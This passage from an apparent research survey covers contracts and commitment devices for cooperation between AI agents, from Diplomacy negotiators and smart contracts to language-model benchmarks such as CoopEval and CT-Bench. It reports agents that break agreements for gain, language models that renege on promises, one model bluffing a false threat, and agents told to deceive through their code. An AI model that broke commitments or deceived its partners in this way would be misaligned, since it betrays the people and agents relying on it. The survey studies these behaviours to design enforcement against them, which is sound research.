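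The researchers started with agents that had learned to play without communicating, first by imitating human games and then by reinforcement learning. Each agent had a policy network that suggests moves and a value network that estimates every player's chance of winning. The researchers then stopped the training and added hand-written negotiation algorithms, so these agents did not learn to negotiate as DCL agents do. Every contract was between two players and covered only the next turn. There were two protocols:

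- *Mutual Proposal* allows each pair one contract, a promise not to attack each other's provinces or supply centres or help anyone else do so. It takes effect if both propose it. An agent simulates the next turn with and without the contract, and proposes it if its own chance of winning is higher with it.
- *Propose-Choose* lets each agent offer every other player one contract, which lists all the moves that both would make. Each agent then chooses one contract from those it has offered or received, and a contract takes effect if both parties choose it.

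Under Propose-Choose, an agent competes with others for its partner's choice, so a one-sided offer will probably fail. The agents therefore rank contracts by the *Nash bargaining solution*, which selects the deal with the largest product of the two gains:

maximise (uᵢ − dᵢ)(uⱼ − dⱼ)

Here u is a player's chance of winning under the contract and d is its chance without one. Suppose two players have chances of 10% and 20% without a contract. If a contract raises these to 18% and 21%, the product of the players' gains (u − d), in percentage points, is 8 × 1 = 8. If another raises them to 13% and 23%, the product is 3 × 3 = 9. The agents prefer the second contract, even though the first has the larger total gain.

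A player has between 10²¹ and 10⁶⁴ legal actions per turn, so there are far too many possible contracts to compare, and the agents compare only a sample. A player who turns down one contract may also sign another with somebody else. To account for this, the agents simulate several rounds of bargaining among all seven players and set d according to each player's best alternative, so a player with good alternatives can ask for more.

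When contracts were binding, negotiating agents using Propose-Choose won up to 2.49 times as often as agents that could not communicate. With Mutual Proposal, they won up to 1.56 times as often. The advantage grew with the number of negotiators. Since only one player can win, these gains came at the expense of the agents that could not communicate, as in the alliance games of Hughes and colleagues.

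Kramár and colleagues then let some agents break their contracts. A *Simple Deviator* signs contracts as other negotiators do but chooses its moves as if it had not. A *Conditional Deviator* assumes that its partner will keep the contract, and breaks the contract itself whenever it expects to gain by doing so. Both did better than negotiators that always kept their contracts, and the Conditional Deviator won two to three times as often as those negotiators. Breaking agreements therefore gave agents about as large an advantage as being able to make them.

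The honest negotiators were easy victims because they went on trusting agents that had cheated them, so the researchers tried two defences. *Binary Negotiators* refuse all further contracts with an agent that has broken one. *Sanctioning Agents* go further and try to make the offender lose. For the rest of the game they maximise

Vᵢ − αVⱼ

where Vᵢ is the agent's own chance of winning, Vⱼ is the offender's, and α is 1 in the experiments. Suppose one move leaves the agent with a 20% chance and the offender with 30%, and another leaves them with 18% and 22%. The agent chooses the second, because −4 is better than −10, and gives up 2 percentage points of its own chance to take 8 from the offender.

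Binary Negotiators greatly reduced the Conditional Deviators' advantage and in some games reversed it. Sanctioning Agents did even better. When they outnumbered the deviators, a deviator won much less often than a Sanctioning Agent did.

However, these deviators cheated at the first small opportunity. Kramár and colleagues also built a *Learned Deviator*, which keeps its contracts until the immediate gain from breaking one is large enough and the other players are too weak to retaliate effectively. They tuned both thresholds for play against six Sanctioning Agents.

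| Learned Deviator against six Sanctioning Agents | Mutual Proposal | Propose-Choose |
|---|---|---|
| How much more often it won than a Sanctioning Agent | 1.7% | 1.0% |
| Contracts it kept | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Average turn in which it broke a contract | 82 | 93 |
| Average length of those games, in turns | 101 | 110 |
| Share of those games it won | 53.1% | 52.6% |

Sanctions therefore reduced the gain from cheating, from a factor of two or three to less than 2%. If every game had a single winner, the Learned Deviator would win about 14.5% of games under Mutual Proposal and each Sanctioning Agent about 14.2%. The Learned Deviator waits for a position in which it is likely to win anyway, so the 53% figure overstates how much a betrayal helps. It also waits until more than four fifths of the game is over, when little time is left for retaliation.

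The remaining advantage is small, but a more capable cheat might gain more, since the Learned Deviator could adjust only two thresholds. The sanctions may also not last. An agent that punishes an offender ends up worse off, while the others benefit, so agents that kept learning might leave the punishing to others or start to cheat themselves. Kramár and colleagues found that a population of Sanctioning Agents is close to an equilibrium but not at one. They suggest that repeated games against the same opponents, or a record of past behaviour, could help keep cooperation stable.

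### Compensation for a broken promise

Players who meet only once have no chance to retaliate, but they can agree beforehand on a penalty for breaking their agreement. *Good Agreements Make Good Friends* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2013) examines when such agreements spread in a population. Each player in its model has a fixed strategy for a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, but tends to copy players who earn more and occasionally switches strategy at random.

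The paper's numerical example adds 2 to the payoffs used here, so mutual cooperation gives each player 1, mutual defection gives each 0, a lone defector gets 2, and a lone cooperator gets −1. A *proposer* offers to cooperate and pays ε to arrange the agreement. If the other player refuses, they do not play and both get 0. If the other player accepts and then defects, it pays the proposer compensation K. The table shows the average payoffs for ε = 0.4 and K = 4.

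| Partner's strategy | Proposer gets | Partner gets | Two such partners get, each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposes too | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Always cooperates | 0.6 | 1 | 1 |
| Always defects and refuses agreements | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Accepts, then defects (*fake committer*) | 2.6 | −2 | 0 |
| Cooperates only under an agreement and never pays for one (*free rider*) | 0.6 | 1 | 0 |

Two proposers get 0.8 each because either is equally likely to pay the 0.4.

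To compare two strategies, Han and colleagues ask which is more likely to take over a population of the other, starting from a single player. In a large population, it is the strategy that earns more when half the players follow each. Against free riders, proposers therefore spread if

(1 − ε/2) + (1 − ε) > 1 + 0, or ε < 2/3

Against fake committers, they spread if

(1 − ε/2) + (K − 1 − ε) > (2 − K) + 0, or K > 1 + 3ε/4

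More generally, if cooperating costs a player *c* and gives the other *b*, the conditions are ε < 2(b − c)/3 and K > c + 3ε/4. The cost of arranging an agreement, ε, must be less than two thirds of the net gain from cooperation, and the compensation, K, must exceed the cost of cooperating plus three quarters of ε. With *c* = 1 and ε = 0.4, the compensation must be more than 1.3.

Han and colleagues simulated 100 players with a compensation of 4. When the cost of arranging an agreement was low, nearly all players were proposers most of the time. When the cost passed the limit, free riders became the most common type. Cooperation was never completely secure, because players who always cooperate avoid the cost of proposing and can replace the proposers. Defectors then exploit these cooperators until proposers return.

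These conditions also show how reliable enforcement has to be. If an offender pays compensation only with probability *p*, then *p*K replaces K. With ε = 0.4 and K = 4, *p* must be above 0.325, so collecting compensation for one broken agreement in three is enough. Raising the compensation can make up for weaker enforcement if offenders can pay it.

Proposers can also insist that the other player share the cost of the agreement. This raises the limit on ε from 2/3 to 2, because free riders must then pay their part or not play. Agreed compensation was also more effective than punishment without an agreement, which had to reduce a defector's payoff by about 14 to produce as much cooperation at a similarly small cost to the punisher.

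In a later model, from *Synergy between intention recognition and commitments in cooperation dilemmas*, players first try to predict what their partner will do, and pay for an agreement only when they are unsure. *When agreement-accepting free-riders are a necessary evil for the evolution of cooperation*, another later paper, reports that free riders can even be useful, because proposers who cannot tell in advance who will accept an agreement need free riders to help isolate defectors.

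All of this assumes that someone can penalize a player who breaks a commitment. *Words are not Wind* (2023) raises this objection and relies on public joint promises and reputation instead. The objection is fair, because we can use the model to work out how much enforcement is needed but not where it would come from. The model's players also choose from a short list of strategies, so the results don't show that reinforcement learners would discover suitable terms by themselves.

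### Paying to leave

If circumstances change, perfect enforcement may force the parties to carry out a plan that no longer makes sense. This risk is small in a Markov commitment game with one-step plans, because the agents act immediately after voting, but it grows when a plan binds them for many steps.

In *Advantages of a Leveled Commitment Contracting Protocol*, Sandholm and Lesser (1996) proposed contracts that either party can leave by paying the other a penalty fixed in advance. They called this *leveled commitment* because the size of the penalty determines how firmly each party is bound.

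*Leveled Commitment Contracts and Strategic Breach* (Sandholm and Lesser, 2001) gives an example in which no rigid contract is possible. A client needs a job done, and a supplier has time for one job. If they make no contract, each waits for an outside offer. The client's offer is equally likely to be any price from 0 to 100, so the client expects to pay 50. The supplier's is equally likely to be any price from 0 to 110, so the supplier expects to earn 55. No fixed price suits both, because the client would pay at most 50 and the supplier would accept no less than 55.

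Suppose a client and a supplier agree on a price of 52.5. The client can break the agreement by paying 30, and the supplier by paying 20. The supplier has to decide first whether to do so, and neither knows the other's outside offer.

1. If the supplier stays, the client leaves when its outside offer is below 52.5 − 30 = 22.5, which happens 22.5% of the time.
2. The supplier would seem to gain by leaving for any offer above 52.5 + 20 = 72.5. But if it stays, there is a 22.5% chance that the client will leave and pay it 30, while the supplier can still take its outside offer. Allowing for this, it leaves only for an offer above about 87.
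3. On average, the client pays about 45.8 in total instead of 50, and the supplier earns about 61.7 instead of 55.

The client and the supplier both gain, because each can take an unusually good outside offer and compensate the other for leaving. But if the supplier's outside offer is between 72.5 and 87, it stays in the hope that the client will pay to leave, so the parties may keep a contract that both would rather end. Sandholm and Lesser prove that leveled commitment can be better for both parties despite this behaviour.

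If there is a limit to how good outside offers can be, a leveled contract can set penalties so high that nobody leaves, which makes it equivalent to a rigid contract. The best leveled contract is therefore never worse than the best rigid one. It is strictly better if there is some chance that the client's outside price will be lower than what the supplier can expect to earn elsewhere, or that the supplier's outside offer will be higher than what the client can expect to pay elsewhere.

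With a penalty for leaving, each party judges its own situation, and nobody has to verify the reason. Writing the exceptions into the contract instead would require the parties to foresee every relevant event. The list could grow enormously, and if only one party observed an event, it could lie about it.

The penalty has to be well chosen, though. Like the fine in a formal contract, it must be above 1 to sustain cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. With a penalty of 2, which equals the other player's loss, both players cooperate in an ordinary round. If an accident then lowers one player's payoff from cooperating by 5, that player would get −6 by keeping the agreement and gets 0 − 2 = −2 by leaving. The other player receives the penalty and gets −3 + 2 = −1, the same as under mutual cooperation. A rigid agreement would have left the first player 4 worse off without benefiting the second.

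Leveled commitment still requires enforcement, since somebody must collect the penalty. But it may make enforcement easier, because moving money is often simpler than making an agent act.

### Enforcement devices for software agents

People rely on courts to enforce contracts, but a court is slow for programs that make many agreements a minute, and it may not be able to find an anonymous agent's owner. Software agents can also do some things people can't, such as letting a partner read the program that will make their decisions.

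Code inspection can in principle verify a whole strategy, including how it responds to other strategies, as the theory of conditional commitment requires. But Schlegel and Sun (2025), in *Conditional Recall*, point out that inspection fails if the partner cannot see all of the code or if the owner can change it afterwards. Neural networks are also hard to verify because an inspector can run a copy of the network in many situations but rarely in all of them, so a network that cooperates in every test may still defect in a rare state.

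A *smart contract* is a program that runs on a blockchain, a shared record kept by many computers. Neither party can alter the program alone, which addresses the risk of later changes. It can also hold deposits. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, it could enforce the formal contract's payment of 1.5 by taking that amount from each player in advance and paying a lone defector's deposit to the cooperator.

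The program can verify only events on the blockchain, such as an agent's payment. If an agent commits to having a robot clean a river, somebody has to report whether the robot did so, and may lie. Sun, Stephenson and colleagues (2023), in *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices*, warn that agents may misreport to the device or to a mediator, or block the network to stop rivals' commitments from arriving.

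The people who run the device may also exploit it. On a blockchain, a *block producer* decides the order in which transactions take effect and can often read them first. Suppose an asset trades at 100 and an agent has committed to buy it at any price up to 105. The block producer can buy the asset first, sell it to the agent for up to 105, and keep the difference. Sun and colleagues use such cases to argue that researchers should not assume that a mediator is trustworthy. Several of them work for blockchain organisations and have an interest in these devices, but this part of their argument counts against the devices.

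Sun and colleagues describe two ways to make sure that an agent or a mediator runs the program it promised to run. One is a cryptographic proof, which lets others check a computation without repeating it. In 2023, these proofs made small neural networks such as GPT-2 take 10 to 20 times as long to run. The other is to watch for violations and punish them, which takes less computation but deters cheating only when the gain is smaller than the penalty. The threat of losing a 1 million dollar deposit will not stop an agent that can make 20 million by cheating, and they mention incidents with losses of that size.

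Trusted hardware is much faster. A *trusted execution environment* is a protected part of a processor that even the machine's owner should not be able to read or alter. The chip can issue a signed certificate identifying the program it is running (*remote attestation*). Schlegel and Sun cite a slowdown of at most 7% for language models on recent Nvidia chips. Two agents that don't want to disclose their strategies could also submit their programs to the protected area, which would reveal only whether both will cooperate.

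Researchers have extracted secrets from trusted execution environments by observing how long operations take or which parts of memory a program uses. The parties also have to trust the hardware's manufacturer. Even a perfect certificate shows only which program is running, not whether that program will behave well or its inputs are true. An owner who regrets an agreement may also be able to switch the machine off.

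Attestation would make good and bad commitments equally credible. An owner whose agent never gives way first could use attestation to prove that nobody can retrain the agent, which would make a bargaining deadlock more likely.

Schlegel and Sun propose using the same hardware for a different commitment, a promise to forget. An agent inside the protected area could examine a secret, decide whether to buy it, and lose all memory of it if it declines. The seller could then show the secret without giving it away. Rival countries could also inspect each other's weapons before negotiating, without being able to use what they saw in a later attack. In DiGiovanni and Clifton's example, the risk of such an attack keeps inspectors out.

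Forgetting doesn't always benefit both sides. In one of Schlegel and Sun's examples, a customer visits a shop on two days, and the most they would pay is equally likely to be any amount from 0 to 1. A shop that remembers the customer charges 0.3 on the first day, and on the second day it charges 0.6 if they bought and 0.3 if they didn't. Customers foresee this, so only those who value the product at 0.6 or more buy on the first day, and those who value it between 0.3 and 0.6 wait until the second. The shop earns 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.45 on average. A shop that can prove it forgets charges 0.5 on both days and earns 0.5 on average, but the customer's average gain falls from 0.325 to 0.25.

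The promise to forget is also hard to verify completely. The hardware can certify that the program deletes its memory, but it can't rule out a copy of the secret elsewhere. The agent's answer may also reveal something, since a refusal to buy suggests that the secret was worth little. Schlegel and Sun suggest that several copies of a language model could check one another's reasoning for leaks, but the guarantee would then depend on how well the models detect leaks.

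## Whether language-model agents use commitments well

Most of the agents discussed so far began with no knowledge of the game and learned from rewards over many rounds. Researchers instead give an agent built on a large language model the rules and its goal in words, then ask it for a move, a proposal or a vote. The model's parameters stay fixed during play, so no policy gradient pushes it towards defection, and it doesn't have to find a good plan by chance.

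We can therefore learn little from language-model agents about whether reinforcement learners find good agreements. They are more useful for testing whether a contract or a mediator produces cooperation between agents that can read its terms. They are also selfish because they are instructed to be, and they may follow those instructions imperfectly, whereas a reinforcement learner's selfishness comes from the reward it trains on.

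### Defection without a mechanism

Tewolde and colleagues tested six models in CoopEval: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, a small Qwen3 model, and Gemini 3 Flash both with and without reasoning, which means working through a problem before answering. The prompts told each model to maximise its own points and labelled the actions A0, A1 and so on, to discourage it from reciting a familiar answer. The models played one another in every combination, making more than 50,000 decisions in four games:

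- *Prisoner's Dilemma*: the usual game, with 3 added to every payoff.
- *Public goods game*: the three-player game described earlier, except that the pool grows by half instead of doubling, so a contributor gets back only 0.5 of its own unit.
- *Traveler's Dilemma*: two players each name a price from 2 to 5. If the prices match, each gets that price. Otherwise, the lower bidder gets the lower price plus 2, and the higher bidder gets the lower price minus 2. Undercutting a partner who names 5 by one step brings 6 instead of 5, and this reasoning leads both players down to 2.
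- *Trust Game*: one player decides whether to invest, and the other decides at the same time whether to share the returns. Each gets 10 if both cooperate and 4 if neither does, but an investor whose partner keeps everything gets 0 and the partner gets 20.

Without any mechanism, only GPT-4o, the oldest model, often cooperated. It cooperated about half the time, but only about a fifth of the time in the public goods game.

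*Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) reported that reasoning makes models less cooperative in public goods games. In CoopEval, recent models defected with or without reasoning. But not all language models defect. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) compares models with people, who cooperate 20% to 50% of the time across studies of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each model was either far more cooperative than that or entirely uncooperative. The selfish instructions in CoopEval probably explain part of the difference. They make its baseline a fair starting point for testing mechanisms on selfish agents, but a poor guide to how models behave without them.

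### Four mechanisms compared

With repetition, the same players met again with probability 0.8 after each round and saw what had happened in the last three rounds. With reputation, players changed partners every round. They saw either just their partner's recent record or that record plus those of the partner's earlier partners.

For mediators and contracts, the agents had to write the terms themselves:

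1. Each agent proposes a mediator or a contract. A mediator is a list that gives one action for each possible number of delegating players. A contract gives a whole number of points for each action, which a player who takes that action receives from the others or pays to them.
2. The agents vote for as many of the proposals as they like. The proposal with the most votes wins, with ties broken at random.
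3. Each agent decides whether to sign the winning contract, which takes effect only if all sign, or whether to delegate to the winning mediator.

The table shows how much of the possible gain from cooperation the models achieved on average. 0% is the payoff when everyone defects, and 100% is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The figures for single games are calculated from the average payoffs that Tewolde and colleagues report.

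| Mechanism | Prisoner's Dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's Dilemma | Trust Game | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 3% | 6% | 9% | 7% |
| Repetition | 77% | 33% | 36% | 89% | 59% |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 41% | 17% | 4% | 67% | 32% |
| Reputation, fuller records | 36% | 10% | 2% | 43% | 23% |
| Mediators | 83% | 47% | 67% | 81% | 70% |
| Contracts | 84% | 88% | 71% | 78% | 80% |

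In theory, full cooperation can be an equilibrium under every mechanism tested, so the large differences between mechanisms mostly reflect how well the models used them. The models had the most trouble with reputation. They cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the previous round than with partners that had no record yet, in effect punishing good behaviour. Longer records tended to reduce cooperation further.

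Nearly all of the contracts' lead over mediators comes from the public goods game, which has three players. GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to delegate even to a well-designed mediator, and a larger group is more likely to include one of them. If we draw players at random from the six models, 44% of pairs include neither, compared with 30% of groups of three. A mediator that contributes only when all three players delegate achieves nothing if one doesn't, whereas a signed contract can make contributing a dominant strategy for each player.

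### Writing terms that work

Agents that write their own contracts have to make the incentive to cooperate large enough. In CoopEval's format, this incentive is the number of points the contract gives a player for cooperating minus the number it gives for defecting, and the amount needed differs from game to game.

In the public goods game, contributing lowers a player's payoff by 0.5. Since payments are whole numbers, any contract that pays more for contributing than for not contributing makes it dominant, and 94% of the proposed contracts made it at least weakly dominant. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating lowers a player's payoff by exactly 1, so a payment difference of 1 only makes players indifferent. The figure there was 81%, because Qwen's contracts made cooperation an equilibrium without making it dominant, which in this format can happen only if the difference is exactly 1. In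 the Trust Game, the second player gains 10 by keeping the returns, so the difference has to be at least 10. Claude's contracts succeeded 83% of the time there, and the other models' between 50% and 67%.

Good proposals usually won support. In most games, at least one proposal got every player's vote 70% to 90% of the time, and all the players then signed the winning contract even more often. The group often needed only one well-designed proposal, so the weaker models could benefit from terms they could not have written themselves.

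But the benefits were unequal. On the same scale, Gemini without reasoning averaged 114% under contracts, more than full cooperation would have given it, while Claude averaged 56%. In the public goods game, Claude averaged slightly less than it would have if everyone had defected, though this result varied widely between runs. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts.

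CoopEval lets agents vote only on which contract or mediator will be available, so it does not test agents that bind their own actions by vote. The closest case is the Prisoner's Dilemma with a mediator that cooperates only if both players delegate. Delegating to it has the same consequences as accepting a plan of mutual cooperation in a Markov commitment game, assuming that players defect when a vote fails. The 83% for mediators in the Prisoner's Dilemma is therefore encouraging for binding actions, but the two cases are less alike in larger groups, where a mediator can act for some players while others stay out.

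### Replacing the models that do badly

Users may switch to whichever model earns them the most. Tewolde and colleagues simulated this by starting with equal shares of the six models and updating each model's share 1,000 times. At each step, a model's share xᵢ changes in proportion to

xᵢ · exp(0.1 · uᵢ)

where uᵢ is its average payoff against the current population. A model that earns 1 point more than another therefore gains about 10.5% on it per step.

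Without a mechanism, this selection lowered the average from 7% of the possible gain to 2%, because it removed the models that still cooperated. With repetition, contracts or mediators, it raised the average to between 99% and 100%. The weaker models did worse because they could no longer exploit overly generous partners. In one public goods example with contracts, Qwen earned the second-highest payoff at the start and the second-lowest at the end.

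After selection, repetition did almost as well as contracts, even though it needs nobody to enforce anything. But selection could only choose among six fixed models, so it could not produce a new strategy designed to exploit the cooperators, as a developer might. The researchers could not run the simulation for reputation, where a player meets several different partners within one game.

### Promises on a board of coloured tiles

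In each round of CoopEval's games, the players act at the same time. Many agreements instead require one party to deliver first and trust the other to deliver later. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, by Tim Wyse and colleagues, introduces CT-Bench, a board game with this problem.

Two players, Red and Blue, start in one corner of a four-by-four board and try to reach the opposite corner. Stepping onto a tile costs one chip of the tile's colour. Each player has two green chips, for the green start and goal tiles, and fourteen chips of their own colour. A player who reaches the goal gets 20 points plus 5 for each chip left over, while one who doesn't gets nothing. The shortest route takes six moves, so without help each player can earn at most 70 points, for a total of 140.

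The main version of the game lets a player promise to use its chips for some of the other's later moves in return for a similar promise. Nothing enforces these promises. Keeping a promise uses up a chip, so a player that no longer needs its partner gains 5 points by breaking it.

On 20 of the 80 boards, each player can finish alone. On another 20, the mutually dependent boards, neither can. On the remaining 40, the asymmetric boards, Red can finish alone but Blue cannot.

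Before play begins, the agents may also negotiate a binding contract of one of three types:

- A *coded trading contract* lists the tiles that each player will pay for. A second language model, the judge, turns the negotiated terms into a list that a program can read, and both players must approve it. The program then transfers each chip automatically, and a player that cannot supply a promised chip scores zero.
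- A *natural-language trading contract* covers the same kind of deal, but nobody converts it into a list. The judge rereads the whole negotiation at each move and decides whether the contract covers it.
- A *coded points contract* says how many points, up to 20, each player will give the other if it reaches the goal.

Wyse and colleagues told the agents to be selfish, gave them their best routes, and paired each of six models with a copy of itself. Joint reward is the two players' combined score as a share of 140 points.

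| Model | Promises broken without a contract | Joint reward: no contract | Coded trading | Natural-language trading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1% | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.79 |
| Llama Maverick | 13% | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.77 |
| GPT-4.1 | 23% | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 0.66 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| Llama Scout | 53% | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Qwen3-30B | 94% | 0.52 | 0.82 | 0.60 |
| Average | 32% | 0.77 | 0.89 | 0.75 |

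Coded trading contracts raised the average joint reward from 0.77 to 0.89. Almost all of this increase came from GPT-4.1 and the two Qwen models, which had done worst without a contract. The two Llama models and Haiku had little to gain, though Scout broke more than half its promises.

In another version of the game, players swap chips on the spot, so they don't have to trust their partners to deliver later. Coded trading contracts raised joint reward only from 0.81 to 0.84 in that version. Much of the contracts' value in the main version therefore seems to come from solving the commitment problem, as the theory predicts.

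Points contracts hardly helped in the main version, where joint reward was 0.78. They gave each player a reason to want its partner to reach the goal, but promises to pay for tiles remained non-binding, and the agents still broke 30% of them. Coded trading contracts make the later chip payments themselves binding, so they are closer to an agreement on actions. Binding actions therefore worked better here than binding a payment of points, whereas payments worked better in CoopEval. This was not quite a fair test of payments, because the points depended only on who reached the goal. A fine for each broken promise might have worked much better.

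### A partner that breaks its promises

Copies of one model tend to be equally honest, so self-play cannot show what happens when an honest agent meets a dishonest one. Wyse and colleagues therefore also paired GPT-4.1 with Haiku and with Qwen3-30B on the mutually dependent boards. The table lists the Red player, which moves first, before its opponent, and gives their average points in the same order.

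| Players | No contract | Coded trading | Natural-language trading |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, Qwen3-30B | 0, 8 | 54, 47 | 23, 20 |
| Qwen3-30B, GPT-4.1 | 52, 3 | 65, 49 | 53, 26 |
| GPT-4.1, Haiku | 70, 61 | 60, 60 | 55, 43 |
| Haiku, GPT-4.1 | 63, 71 | 61, 59 | 45, 29 |

When Qwen moved first, it let GPT-4.1 pay for its tiles and then refused to pay in return. Qwen kept 6 of its 102 promises, while GPT-4.1 kept 34 of 43. Enforcing contracts written in code raised GPT-4.1's average score from 3 points to 49 and also raised Qwen's.

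In games with Haiku, which kept every promise, coded contracts lowered the joint total by 10 to 14 points. Without contracts, GPT-4.1 broke 22% to 30% of its promises to Haiku and earned more than Haiku did. The contracts removed most of that difference. A commitment device is therefore most useful to an agent that can't tell whether its partner is honest. Partners that mostly keep their promises can lose more than they gain by negotiating formal terms.

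### Why contracts in plain language did worse

On mutually dependent boards, both players reached the goal less often with a natural-language contract (46% of games) than with no contract (61%), and most often with a coded trading contract (79%).

The agents did not negotiate worse terms in natural language. Under either type of trading contract, the two players together covered about 2.6 tiles per game. But on these boards each player needs two chips from the other, four in all, so the average contract was not enough and the agents had to make further promises during play.

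Agents with coded contracts proposed 3.0 further arrangements per game and accepted 1.4, while those with natural-language contracts proposed 1.4 and accepted 0.7. When agents declined to trade, they cited the existing contract 94% of the time under natural-language contracts and 74% under coded ones, apparently believing that it already covered what they needed.

The format may have encouraged this mistake. A coded contract lists every covered tile, so an agent can compare the list with its route and see what is missing. A long negotiation with offers and counteroffers is harder to check. Wyse and colleagues do not test this explanation directly, but it suggests a simple remedy: give the agents a short summary of what they agreed, even if the contract stays in words.

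Errors by the judge are a less likely cause. Wyse and colleagues found 3 mistakes among 1,155 moves the judge had approved under natural-language contracts. They checked only approved moves, so they would have missed any that the judge wrongly refused to cover.

### Why the stronger player gained little

On asymmetric boards, coded trading contracts raised Blue's average reward by 68% but did not significantly change Red's. Theory predicts instead that Red should take most of the gain, because Red can finish alone and Blue gets nothing without help.

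Suppose Red has a six-move route over red and green tiles, which earns it 70 points without help. If it pays for one red tile so that Blue can finish, and gets nothing back, it ends up with 65. Red could gain from the deal by asking Blue to pay for two blue tiles in return, and then taking a different six-move route that crosses them. Red would then finish with 75 points, and Blue with 65 instead of 0.

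Red therefore has to plan a new route and negotiate the contract at the same time. Wyse and colleagues suggest that the models failed to see such opportunities and settled for balanced terms. Even on asymmetric boards, 49% of coded trading contracts gave both players the same number of tiles.

The agents bargained harder over points, which require no new route. On asymmetric boards, 39% of points contracts promised a payment to only one player. When the two GPT-4.1 agents could see each other's position and chips, Red negotiated a net payment of 12.9 points, compared with 5.1 when they could not. Red also made the first offer in every negotiation and obtained about 60% of the negotiated points even on boards where it had no other advantage.

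Agents can also misjudge what they would get without an agreement. In one published negotiation between two GPT-4.1 agents, Blue insisted that it could finish alone by a longer route, although neither player could finish alone on that board. Red accepted the claim and gave Blue an extra green chip. The right to refuse protects an agent only if it knows what would happen if it refused. Here, Red gave in to a threat that Blue could not have carried out without losing everything.

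These results come from small samples. Each model except GPT-4.1 played each board once per contract type. Running GPT-4.1 five times per board did not change the ranking of the contracts, which makes the ranking more reliable for that model. All six models, like those in CoopEval, are much weaker than the strongest models available in October 2026. More capable models may plan better routes and write better contracts, but they may also be better at recognizing when they would gain by breaking a promise.

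### Contracts and programs in other experiments

Language-model agents had used contracts before these benchmarks. Tewolde and colleagues cite early experiments by Yocum and colleagues (2023) and Yan and colleagues (2024), which covered the Prisoner's Dilemma, public goods games and games with many steps. Yocum and colleagues also used a Minecraft game, where the contracts only changed the agents' rewards.

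Language models can also write code, so they can use the kind of commitment Tennenholtz described, in which each player submits a program that can read the other player's program. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, began by testing whether models understand such programs. They collected 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked models whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time, and 84% of the time after the researchers replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string.

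An agent that misreads one program in eight could make serious mistakes if it relied on its own reading. The test was also fairly easy, because the partner's behaviour never changed. Predicting what two programs will do when each reacts to the other's code is harder.

In a second set of experiments, agents built on the model Kimi K2 wrote programs to play against each other in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game. Each match had ten stages. At each stage, the agents studied the programs their partners had used in the previous stage and wrote new ones, which then played ten rounds. Some agents had instructions to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to deceive where it helped.

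The deceptive agents tried to mislead their partners through their code, for example with feints, but did not score substantially better than their opponents. This result is encouraging for commitment through code, though it comes from a single model playing against itself. The commitments were also short, since an agent could replace its program at the next stage. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner mention an earlier study in which reinforcement learners with transparent policies did not converge to cooperative equilibria, so being able to read a partner's strategy does not lead every kind of agent to cooperate.

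An agent can rely on a proof instead of its own reading of the code. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) proves the outcome of every pairing of eight short programs, using Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step of a proof. People wrote some of the proofs, and an agent built on Claude models produced others. Language models do not play the games in this work, but an agent could use the same technique to confirm what a partner's program will do before relying on it. The technique would work best for short programs like these, and a program that calls a neural network for each decision would be much harder to verify.
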